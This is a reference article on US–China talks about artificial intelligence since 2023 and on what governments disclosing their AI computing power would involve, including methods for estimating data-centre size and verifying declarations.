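# US–China talks on AI and the question of sharing compute data

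## The channels between Washington and Beijing, and why computing power matters

The United States and China have talked about artificial intelligence on and off since November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in California that their governments should hold talks. Officials from the two sides met in Geneva in May 2024. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a government dialogue on AI, as Zhu (2026) reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*. In Washington that September, they agreed on a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, which CBS News called a safety channel in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Scholars and former officials from both countries have also held their own meetings, without their governments, since 2019.

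It is an open question whether these talks bring the two countries closer to compute transparency, which means telling each other how much AI computing power they have. A government would do this by giving the other side, or an international body, information about its AI chips, data centres or largest training runs. The disclosure can range from one national total to the details of single sites. As far as public accounts of the meetings show, neither government had disclosed such information by late November 2026.

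Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two sides to use the new dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. His expectations, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), did not include exchanging figures on chips. On 16 November, Washington announced rules to stop Chinese companies from reaching advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's published summary of the meeting did not mention the chips, as CNA noted in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, and the White House had not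 yet published its own.

### Who sits in the room

Diplomats sort talks like these into tracks according to who attends and on whose behalf. Those two facts determine what the participants can promise.

In Track I talks, diplomats, ministers or heads of state speak for their governments. They can sign an agreement, order their ministries to carry it out, and release figures that the state holds. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) describes the first such meeting on AI between the two countries, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). Although these officials could speak for Washington, the meeting ended without a decision or a joint statement.

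In Track 1.5 talks, officials meet with outside experts. The officials attend in a private capacity, and nothing they say has official weight. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), officials find this useful because they can go beyond their talking points, suggest ideas their government has not adopted, and hear how the other side responds.

The third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue, part of a series that began in 2023, met in Beijing on 25 August 2026 and discussed cooperation on AI, among other subjects. *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (MLex, 2026) repeats a participant list from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. The list includes Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks, but the only American participant it names is the Asia Society, a New York non-profit, so it is unclear whether any serving US official attended. An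 older series on nuclear issues fits the definition more closely. According to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington), it brought together active government and military officials, retired officials and think-tank experts from 2004 to 2019.

Track II talks exclude serving officials. The participants are scientists, scholars, former officials and company staff who speak for themselves, though most of them know their government's position well. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Xu's *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (2025). R. David Edelman, an American participant who once worked in government, said on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that people in such meetings can explore where policies might overlap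 while governments keep "total deniability".

In October 2025, a separate Track II dialogue on the digital economy met in Beijing and discussed semiconductors and AI. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) gives the participants' recommendations. Despite the title, the consensus was among former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry, and it bound no government.

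Official and unofficial talks often take place at the same time. At about the time the envoys met in Geneva in May 2024, American and Chinese experts held separate talks on AI in Thailand, DefenseScoop reported in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Unofficial talks can also become official. USIP and NTI both cite the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began as Track II talks.

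Experts at the unofficial meetings can work out what a declaration of computing power might contain and whether the other side would tolerate it. But releasing a national compute figure requires a government decision, so the experts' proposals have to reach officials who want to use them.

### What compute is, and why anyone would disclose it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. In training, computers process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal settings to improve its outputs. Running one copy of the finished model takes far less computation, but a popular service runs many copies. Both training and running a model require AI chips, which are high-end processors for data centres. One chip would take too long to train a large model, so developers connect thousands of them into an AI cluster that works on a single task.

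*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for using compute to govern AI. One of its examples is a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon's cloud division had announced. A system of eight such chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 systems would draw about 25.5 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Clusters have grown since early 2024.

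They start by comparing what goes into a model: data, algorithms, compute, and the people who put them together. Once somebody publishes or steals data or algorithms, anyone can copy them almost for free, so a state that disclosed its algorithms to a rival would be handing them over. Chips are physical objects, so a government can report that it has 100,000 of them without giving one away. An inspector can count them and also measure how good they are, since each type has a known number of operations per second, memory, and speed of connection to neighbouring chips.

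Large clusters are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues describe data centres that cover several football fields and need large power and cooling systems, and they expect satellite images to reveal most of them. Some could be built underground or inside other industrial sites.

The supply chain offers another way to check a declaration, because so few companies are in it. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC relied on lithography machines from a single Dutch manufacturer, ASML, and Nvidia held more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. An outsider with access to the sellers' records could compare them with what a country said it owned. This seems the least durable part of the case, because it works only for chips from that chain. Sastry and colleagues list decoupling among the risks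 of compute governance, because controls give states and firms that want to escape them a reason to build their own supply chains.

A count of the chips in a cluster would mainly let a rival calculate the most computation that a training run there could use. This maximum is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second and by the length of the run in seconds. Real runs use less. The maximum matters because the compute behind the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010, and the general performance of models had improved fairly predictably as compute grew. Other things being equal, a country with far more compute than another could train a more capable model.

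The idea's main weakness is that chip counts do not show how the chips are used. The same 20,000 chips could be training a new model, answering customers' questions or doing military work, and the building would look the same in a satellite image. Sastry and colleagues write that finding a data centre is not enough to identify the models inside it, and that most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware. They also cite older estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that 80 to 90% of AI workloads involved running models rather than training them, so a large stock of chips is poor evidence of a large training effort.

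Chip ownership doesn't show who is doing what either, because most AI developers rent their chips through the cloud. Somebody would have to monitor the work itself, and data centre owners would have to report on their customers. Asking a rival state for this is much more intrusive than asking for a compute figure. Even then, the reports could miss narrow systems, some of them military, that pose serious risks without needing much compute.

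### The Woodside summit of November 2023

None of this was on the public agenda when the two governments first agreed to talk. Biden hosted Xi on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli Estate, a country house in Woodside, south of San Francisco, during that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Radio Free Asia later counted AI as one of the day's three major agreements, alongside the return of military-to-military contacts and cooperation against the trade in fentanyl ingredients. Xinhua reported the AI agreement in a separate bulletin, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).

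The two governments described the talks differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) gives AI one sentence, which presents the talks as a way to deal with "the risks of advanced AI systems" and make the technology safer. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the talks among areas for "dialogue and cooperation" and reports that Xi named AI among the fields where the two countries share interests. So Washington had agreed to discuss dangers, while Beijing had agreed to something closer to a partnership. Ryan Hass, who hosted the Brookings podcast, said the two sides then arrived in Geneva with different expectations of the agenda.

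The AI item was also less specific than the items around it. The leaders set up a working group on drugs and revived military meetings that already had names and members. For AI, neither readout gives a date, place or agenda, or names a body to do the work.

At Woodside, Xi told Biden that American export controls (the US rules that limit China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools, among other technology) seriously hurt China's legitimate interests. He called the stifling of Chinese technology a form of containment. According to the American account, Biden replied that he would continue to prevent the use of advanced US technology against US security. Neither side's readout mentions how much computing power either country had. The closest item is "export control enforcement" in the White House's list of continuing consultations, which concerns who may receive controlled American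 goods.

### Chronology to November 2026

Biden and Xi met again in Lima a year later, their third meeting as presidents, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, according to Fudan University (2026).

By September, economic officials were also handling AI. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on the 20th. *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (eNCA, 2026) reported that the two sides discussed a communication channel for AI concerns. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report published by China Daily, also places the AI exchange within trade consultations. After the Washington summit that followed, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to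 "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for advanced AI.

| Date | Event | Channel | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2019 | Brookings and Tsinghua University begin their dialogue | Track II | Xu |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree at Woodside to hold government talks on AI | Track I (leaders) | White House |
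| 14 May 2024 | Officials hold the first US–China government meeting on AI, in Geneva | Track I | China-US Focus |
| May 2024 | American and Chinese experts discuss AI in Thailand | Track II | DefenseScoop |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Track I (leaders) | White House |
| 28–31 October 2025 | The eighth Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy meets in Beijing | Track II | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations |
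| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold a government dialogue on AI | Track I (leaders) | Zhu; Fudan University |
| 25 August 2026 | The third China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue meets in Beijing | Track 1.5 | MLex |
| 20 September 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng meet in New York; the two sides discuss an AI communication channel | Track I | eNCA |
| Late September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Washington on an AI incident channel and a dialogue | Track I (leaders) | CBS News; Berkowitz |
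| 10 November 2026 | Bessent describes the planned dialogue in a speech in New York | US statement | The Straits Times |
| 16 November 2026 | The US restricts Chinese firms' use of American AI chips in overseas data centres | US measure | The Straits Times |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Track I (leaders) | The Straits Times |

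## What compute transparency means, level by level

Compute transparency can mean anything from agreeing on how to count AI chips to letting foreign inspectors count them. The five-level scale below is this reference's own, and neither government uses it. It runs roughly from least to most revealing. A state could skip levels, for example by announcing new clusters without listing old ones.

| Level | What a government hands over | What the other side learns | Evidence of having reached it |
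| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Shared definitions and counting methods | Agreed rules for counting, without any data | How to read later figures | A text adopted by both governments that defines an AI chip, a cluster and a unit of computing power |
| 2. National totals | One figure for the country's AI chips or computing power | The rough size of the country's AI effort | A dated official figure with its counting method, open to the other government or an international body |
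| 3. List of sites | The location, owner and size of each large site | Where the computing power is and which sites could host a very large training run | An official list whose receipt the other side confirms |
| 4. Notice of new clusters or large training runs | Dates and sizes, in advance | What the country is about to be able to do | A notice dated before the event, under a rule that requires more of them |
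| 5. Inspection or technical monitoring | Access to buildings, records or measurements | Whether the declarations are true | A completed visit, or instruments whose readings reach the other side |

Agreeing on shared definitions would reveal nothing about either country's chips, so it would only be preparation for compute transparency, but it would still solve a real problem. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme aimed to raise national capacity to 300 exaFLOPS in 2025, or 3 × 10²⁰ calculations per second, in 32-bit arithmetic. *Colossus 2* (2026), a page in the research organisation Epoch AI's public database of AI data centres, lists a peak of 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second for one site in Tennessee. The two figures are not directly comparable because the American one is in 8-bit arithmetic, which uses shorter and less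 precise numbers, and a chip can do far more of those calculations per second. Without that adjustment, the Tennessee site would appear to have about seven times the capacity that China planned for the whole country.

The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as an AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the definition in the American export controls. Beijing might object to this definition, since Xi has called the controls containment. The two sides would also need a rule for what counts as a single site. Epoch AI treats buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre if they are less than about 10 km apart. Finally, they would have to agree on whether figures in megawatts include cooling, which can change them by 20 to 40%.

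A national total would be the first real disclosure. A list of sites would go further by showing whether the chips are in one enormous cluster or hundreds of small ones.

Advance notice is more useful for training runs than for buildings. At Colossus 2, satellite images showed builders clearing land at the end of February 2025, and Epoch AI believes the first 110,000 chips were running by about mid-October. Anyone who bought the images had months of warning. Satellite images don't show when a developer will start a training run or how many chips it will use.

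### What does not count

Governments and companies can be open about AI without disclosing anything about their computing power. A safety policy describes what a developer intends to do before it releases a dangerous model, and an incident report explains what went wrong. Methods for testing models, which Bessent expected the two sides to exchange, would let one country repeat the other's measurements. Washington and Beijing could share all of these without either learning whether the other had one million AI chips or ten million.

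Some disclosures are harder to assign to a level. China's figure of 300 exaFLOPS is a public national statistic, but it is a target and covers the country's computing capacity in general. Hanso also gives counts for 2023, including 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres, but a facility can hold any number of AI chips or none. A statistic would reach level 2 if it gave the AI computing power installed on a stated date and explained the counting method. The government would not have to send it to Washington, because publishing it would make it available to every state. The disclosure would remain one-sided until the other side published its own.

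A company's announcement about its data centre does not count as disclosure by a government, even if it is more detailed than anything the two governments are publicly known to have told each other. SpaceX described Colossus 2 in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. The filing gives about 110,000 processors and 210 megawatts for the first cluster at the site, with similar figures for the later ones. SpaceX was informing investors, and the US government did not vouch for the numbers or promise to update them. A press release is weaker still, since a company can choose what to put in it. If Washington copied the same numbers into an official list and vouched for them, they would become part of a level 3 disclosure.

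The last hard case is an incident warning that names a cluster. Suppose Washington used the new incident channel to tell Beijing that a model in a particular data centre had attacked outside computers. Beijing would learn that the data centre existed and perhaps who ran it. If the warning also included the number of chips, it would disclose the size of one site on one occasion. This would still be incident reporting, because a site list has to cover sites where nothing has gone wrong, and a notice has to arrive before the event.

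### From 946 megawatts to a training run

Epoch AI put the IT power of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts (MW) in August 2026, and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still gave that figure in November. IT power is the electricity that the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a rival most of the steps needed to estimate the number of chips and their speed from that one figure.

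1. Some of the power goes to equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI allows 14% on top of the servers' own power, so the servers get 946 ÷ 1.14 = 830 MW.
2. SpaceX's filing gives 440,000 chips and about 830 MW for the clusters together, or 1.89 kilowatts per chip with its share of the server. Dividing 830 MW by that gives 440,000 chips.
3. Epoch AI's totals imply a peak of 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for each chip. The site's peak is therefore 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second.
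4. A hundred days are 8.64 million seconds. At peak speed throughout, the site could do 1.9 × 10²⁸ operations.
5. Real training runs fall short of the peak, because chips wait for data and for each other. If a run achieves 40% of it, the result is 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations.

The 40% figure is an assumption for illustration. The calculation also assumes that the whole site works on one training run for 100 days without a break and that the developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic, as Epoch AI believes most leading developers do.

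This example is circular because Epoch AI got its 946 MW by adding the 14% to the 830 MW in SpaceX's filing, so working backwards returns SpaceX's own chip count. The independent evidence is the equipment Epoch AI could see at the site, where the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Both figures fit the filing, which matters because SpaceX described the last 220,000 chips as a coming expansion.

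The filing's word "processors" could also be misread, because Nvidia sells a "superchip" that contains two of these chips. If SpaceX had been counting superchips, the site would have 880,000 chips drawing 0.94 kilowatts each. Even the older H100 draws more than that, at 1.3 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server, so the lower count of 440,000 chips is much more plausible.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its last row uses Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which describes a Chinese site with 170 MW of IT power and Huawei's own chips.

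| Assumption changed | Chips in the run | Operations in 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 440,000 | 7.6 × 10²⁷ |
| The run achieves 30% of peak speed | 440,000 | 5.7 × 10²⁷ |
| The run achieves 50% of peak speed | 440,000 | 9.5 × 10²⁷ |
| True power is 1.4 times lower (676 MW) | 314,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| True power is 1.4 times higher (1,324 MW) | 616,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Half the site works on the run | 220,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |
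| The chips are H100s | 651,000 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ |
| The chips are Huawei's, in the same mix as at Horinger | 625,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

Cleanview, which also studies the site from satellite images, puts it at roughly 550,000 chips. That would raise the result to 9.5 × 10²⁷.

The type of chip matters more here than the usual error in the power estimate. With Huawei's chips, the same 946 MW would yield only about 40% as many operations. A useful declaration of computing power by the two governments therefore has to name the chips, because megawatts alone would make China's sites look about two and a half times as capable as they are, relative to America's newest.

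The assumption that one run uses the whole site is probably the least reliable. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and Cursor as users of Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI, and warns that operators can divide a data centre among many jobs.

### How outsiders estimate a cluster

Epoch AI's researchers usually start from a news report, a company statement or somebody else's database, then look for the building. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. A modern AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having large cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. In China a building often covers the substation, but the cables leaving it remain visible.

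Cooling equipment is the best clue to a data center's size, because the hardware turns its electricity into heat that the fans have to remove. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can handle, given its type and the number and size of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building gave almost exactly the same figure. But the method can also produce large errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one kind of cooler for another and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

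Permits are a second source of evidence. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists how many there are and how much power each can supply. Some applications include blueprints. For the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, which gave figures from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. By its own analysis, its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

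Power records are less dependable, because an outsider needs the electricity company's cooperation to get them and a data centre can generate its own power. Cleanview reports that Colossus 2 has no utility power, so a check of the grid would have missed one of the largest AI data centres in the world. Satellite images do show the turbines that supply it, just across the state line in Mississippi.

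These methods work less well in China. Permits often aren't online outside the United States, and Epoch AI names none among its sources for Horinger. The chips are also harder to identify. According to its *AI data centers updates*, on 6 November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of the computing power at another Huawei site, Wuhu, by nearly half, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100.) Its estimate of the site's electrical power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, because the revision was about which chips were inside.

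Outsiders also miss sites elsewhere, partly because many below 100 MW never make the news. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. It calculates the world total from chip sales instead. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) notes that the sales figures come from financial reports and analysts' estimates, since companies often don't publish exact numbers.

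A government would also want to repeat the analysis before accusing a rival of lying. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own model to companies.

### Checking a declaration

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, says a state's declaration should be correct, meaning that what the state reported is true, and complete, meaning that the state left nothing out. The paper would require declarations about both who owns large clusters and what the users do with them.

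To declare a national total or a list of sites, a state needs to disclose only what exists and who owns it. Baker and colleagues consider this less sensitive because a competitor can do little with it directly. They acknowledge that an enemy could attack the sites, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. A declaration of use would cover the finished models, the training data and the code, so Baker and colleagues want secure computers to examine these and release only a short answer, such as whether the model complied with a rule.

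Outside estimates can only roughly check a declaration. Suppose Washington declared 300,000 chips at Colossus 2 instead of 440,000. By the steps above, 300,000 chips need about 645 MW. The cooling equipment suggests 850 MW, which is 1.3 times as much and within Epoch AI's usual error. Washington could also say it had installed the cooling early, for chips still to come. Beijing could reasonably question the figure, but it could not prove from the cooling that nearly a third of the chips had been left out. A declaration of 150,000 chips would be much harder to defend, because the cooling would be more than two and a half times what the chips needed.

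It is harder to verify that the list is complete. If a large AI data centre appears in satellite images but not on the list, the other side can ask about it at once, but failing to find such a site doesn't prove that none exists. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement. They add that hiding a data centre takes specialised contractors and more staff, any of whom might reveal it.

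Scher and Thiergart are more worried about small sites. Developers are learning to train one model across several data centres, so a state could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A site with 1,000 H100s would draw about 1 MW, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, finds nothing in its power use to distinguish it from a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse.

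How much a hidden network matters depends on what the declaration is for. A hidden network of 100,000 H100s would have about 9% of the computing power of Colossus 2, so missing it would hardly change a comparison between the two countries. But it could defeat a ban on training models above a certain capability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year, so a hidden network of a fixed size could train more capable models over time.

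Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Each country would report where its AI data centres are and how many chips each contains, and keep a registry up to date. Inspectors would visit, check a random sample of chips against the registry, and install cameras so that nobody could move the chips unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think this is technically possible today but politically difficult. The alternative is to use chips that report their own location, which the two judged in 2024 to be at least two years away. Existing chips probably could not resist tampering by a capable state.

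The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also relies on purchase records, because even a secret government programme probably bought its chips from a traceable seller. At sites like Horinger, though, Huawei both owns the data centre and makes the chips, so an outsider would need Beijing's permission to see the records.

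Baker and colleagues propose security features inside the chips to check what they are doing, or separate devices that monitor the data passing between chips or measure their power use. They expect states could get around all of these until engineers develop them much further. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage could start sooner, but nobody knows how reliable they would be against a government that chose its staff carefully.

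## The Geneva talks of May 2024: an exchange of views

In diplomacy, an exchange of views is a meeting where each side explains its policies and concerns without agreeing to anything. Each government may publish its own summary, called a readout, but they sign no joint text. Each side can learn what the other cares about and raise complaints in person.

Before the Geneva meeting, the White House promised only that the delegations would "exchange views" on how the two governments understand and address the risks of advanced AI. A US official quoted in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024) ruled out particular deliverables and expected no joint statement. The agenda included how the two countries define "risk" and "safety", what each was doing at home, and how the world should govern AI.

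American officials also ruled out some subjects before the talks began. *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, by Martina and Hunnicutt, reports that one official said the talks would not promote technical collaboration of any kind and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". Those policies include the export controls, which Beijing most wanted Washington to change.

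### Seven hours in a Geneva hotel

US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the talks. On 14 May, about nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024).

Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology and national security at the White House National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The ministry also has an arms control department, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that neither government put its arms control officials in charge.

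Both governments published the same list of participating bodies.

| Side | Body | Its work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US | National Security Council | Coordinates security policy for the president |
| US | State Department | Diplomacy |
| US | Commerce Department | Runs the export controls on chips; also sets technical standards |
| China | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Diplomacy |
| China | Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission | Coordinates foreign policy for the Communist Party |
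| China | Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy |
| China | National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | State planning, including the national network of computing hubs |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulates the internet and public AI services |
| China | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Oversees the electronics and telecoms industries, including chips and data centres |

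Three of these bodies matter for compute. NDRC and MIIT are both involved in "Eastern Data, Western Computing", the programme behind China's 300-exaFLOPS target, and they are among the first bodies a Chinese leader would ask for a national compute figure. The third, on the US side, is the Commerce Department, which decides which American chips China may buy.

The presence of Commerce Department officials doesn't show that anybody discussed compute figures. Beijing had a grievance about chips, and Commerce was the department to hear it. Commerce also had a reason to attend a meeting about safety even if chips never came up, because it housed the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models. The readouts don't identify which Commerce offices sent someone or name any participant below the three chairs.

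### Two readouts of one meeting

Both governments published their readouts on 15 May. The American text is in The American Presidency Project's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Yang's department posted the Chinese one on WeChat, and the newsletter Geopolitechs reproduces it with an English translation.

| Point | US readout | Chinese readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
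| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and managing risk | AI risks, global governance and other concerns |
| Benefits of AI | Sustainable development in rich and poor countries | Economic and social development; AI that puts people first |
| Who should set the rules | A global consensus on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | A widely accepted framework, with the United Nations in the lead |
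| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | US restrictions and pressure on China in AI |
| Shared conclusion | None | AI brings both opportunities and risks |
| What comes next | Washington sees a need for open lines of communication | Both sides will carry out what their leaders agreed in San Francisco |
| Amount of computing power | No mention | No mention |

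Washington objected to how China uses AI, while Beijing objected to US limits on what China can obtain. Neither gave details in public. The White House spokesperson did not explain what kind of misuse she meant, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday. A US official had told reporters beforehand that China's rapid use of AI in its civilian, military and security sectors often undermined American and allied security, which is probably close to what she meant. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, says that Beijing's "restrictions" clearly meant the export controls.

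The two sides discussed "other issues of mutual concern", according to the English version in Geopolitechs and *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese original (*gezi guanqie*) means issues of concern to each side separately, which better describes a meeting where one delegation raised misuse and the other raised export controls.

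Only the Chinese readout attributes a conclusion to both governments, and few people would dispute that conclusion, which is that AI has opportunities and risks. The difference over the rules for AI is more serious. Every country has a voice at the United Nations, including the many developing countries whose support China seeks, and the Associated Press observed that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States.

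Neither readout mentions nuclear weapons, but the Japan Times reports that officials from both sides stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as focused on military uses of AI. The readouts don't support that description, and the list of participants includes neither country's defence ministry.

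### What the participants said later

Most of what is known about the mood at the talks comes from Americans speaking two years later. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four attendees said the Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Center gave a similar account in a WVIA radio interview, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He said his counterparts were professional and courteous but had "decided to play for geopolitical advantage", while his own side took the assignment seriously.

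The Americans disagree about why. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. He also believes they found talk of losing control of AI rather abstract, because China was less intent on building artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at any intellectual task). Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, told the Los Angeles Times that he doubts China was so uninterested in the risks or so unaware of them. If Sullivan is right, Chinese officials might engage more once they saw the danger. That is less likely if Remler is right, because they would already have understood the danger and chosen to talk about chips.

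Several analysts fault the choice of delegates. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* also criticizes Beijing for sending diplomats instead of engineers. However, four of the six Chinese bodies on the participant list deal with technology or industry, though they may have sent staff from their international offices. Unlike Singer, the Asia Society paper describes the American team, too, as generalists from the diplomatic and security staff, and it finds technical expertise "sorely lacking" in Geneva.

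In these reports, no named Chinese participant gives a comparable account. Chinese scholars who commented at the time blamed Washington. Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University told the Global Times that the United States tends to weaponise AI to protect its lead, and that the Chinese delegation had been right to object. The two sides therefore more or less agree that export controls took up much of the conversation, but they disagree about whether the subject was a diversion or central to the talks.

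### The second round that never met

Wang Yi and Sullivan returned to the subject near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) says they discussed "progress and next steps" on the Woodside commitments, including AI safety, but doesn't mention a second round.

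Even if China had treated Geneva as a nuisance, it had reason to agree to meet again at an appropriate time. The agreement committed it to nothing, and continuing the dialogue gave it another place to complain about chips. A month later, Peng (2024), in *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI*, took the agreement at face value and called the first round a good beginning.

Biden left office on 20 January 2025 without a second round of talks. Neither government appears to have explained why, but the circumstances suggest several reasons. Fewer than five months remained after the August meeting, with the American election in the middle of them, and Chinese officials had little reason to make commitments to an administration that might be gone by the new year. Sullivan recalls that Xi and Wang were less worried than the Americans and expected a long process, so they may have been content to leave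 the date open. Washington also still refused to negotiate about the one thing Beijing wanted.

It is clearer why the talks didn't resume under the next president. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and found them uninterested. A week after Geneva, RSIS had listed a suspension of the talks among the risks of a Trump victory. The Asia Society paper adds that the talks lapsed partly because they depended on a few diplomats and White House staff, and no agency with technical knowledge of advanced models had a stake in continuing them. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks for two years. They returned to the subject in 2026 through trade negotiations led by the US Treasury.

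### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two countries did cooperate on AI at the UN General Assembly in New York during the same months. On 21 March 2024, the Assembly adopted a resolution drafted by the United States on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. On 1 July, it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote.

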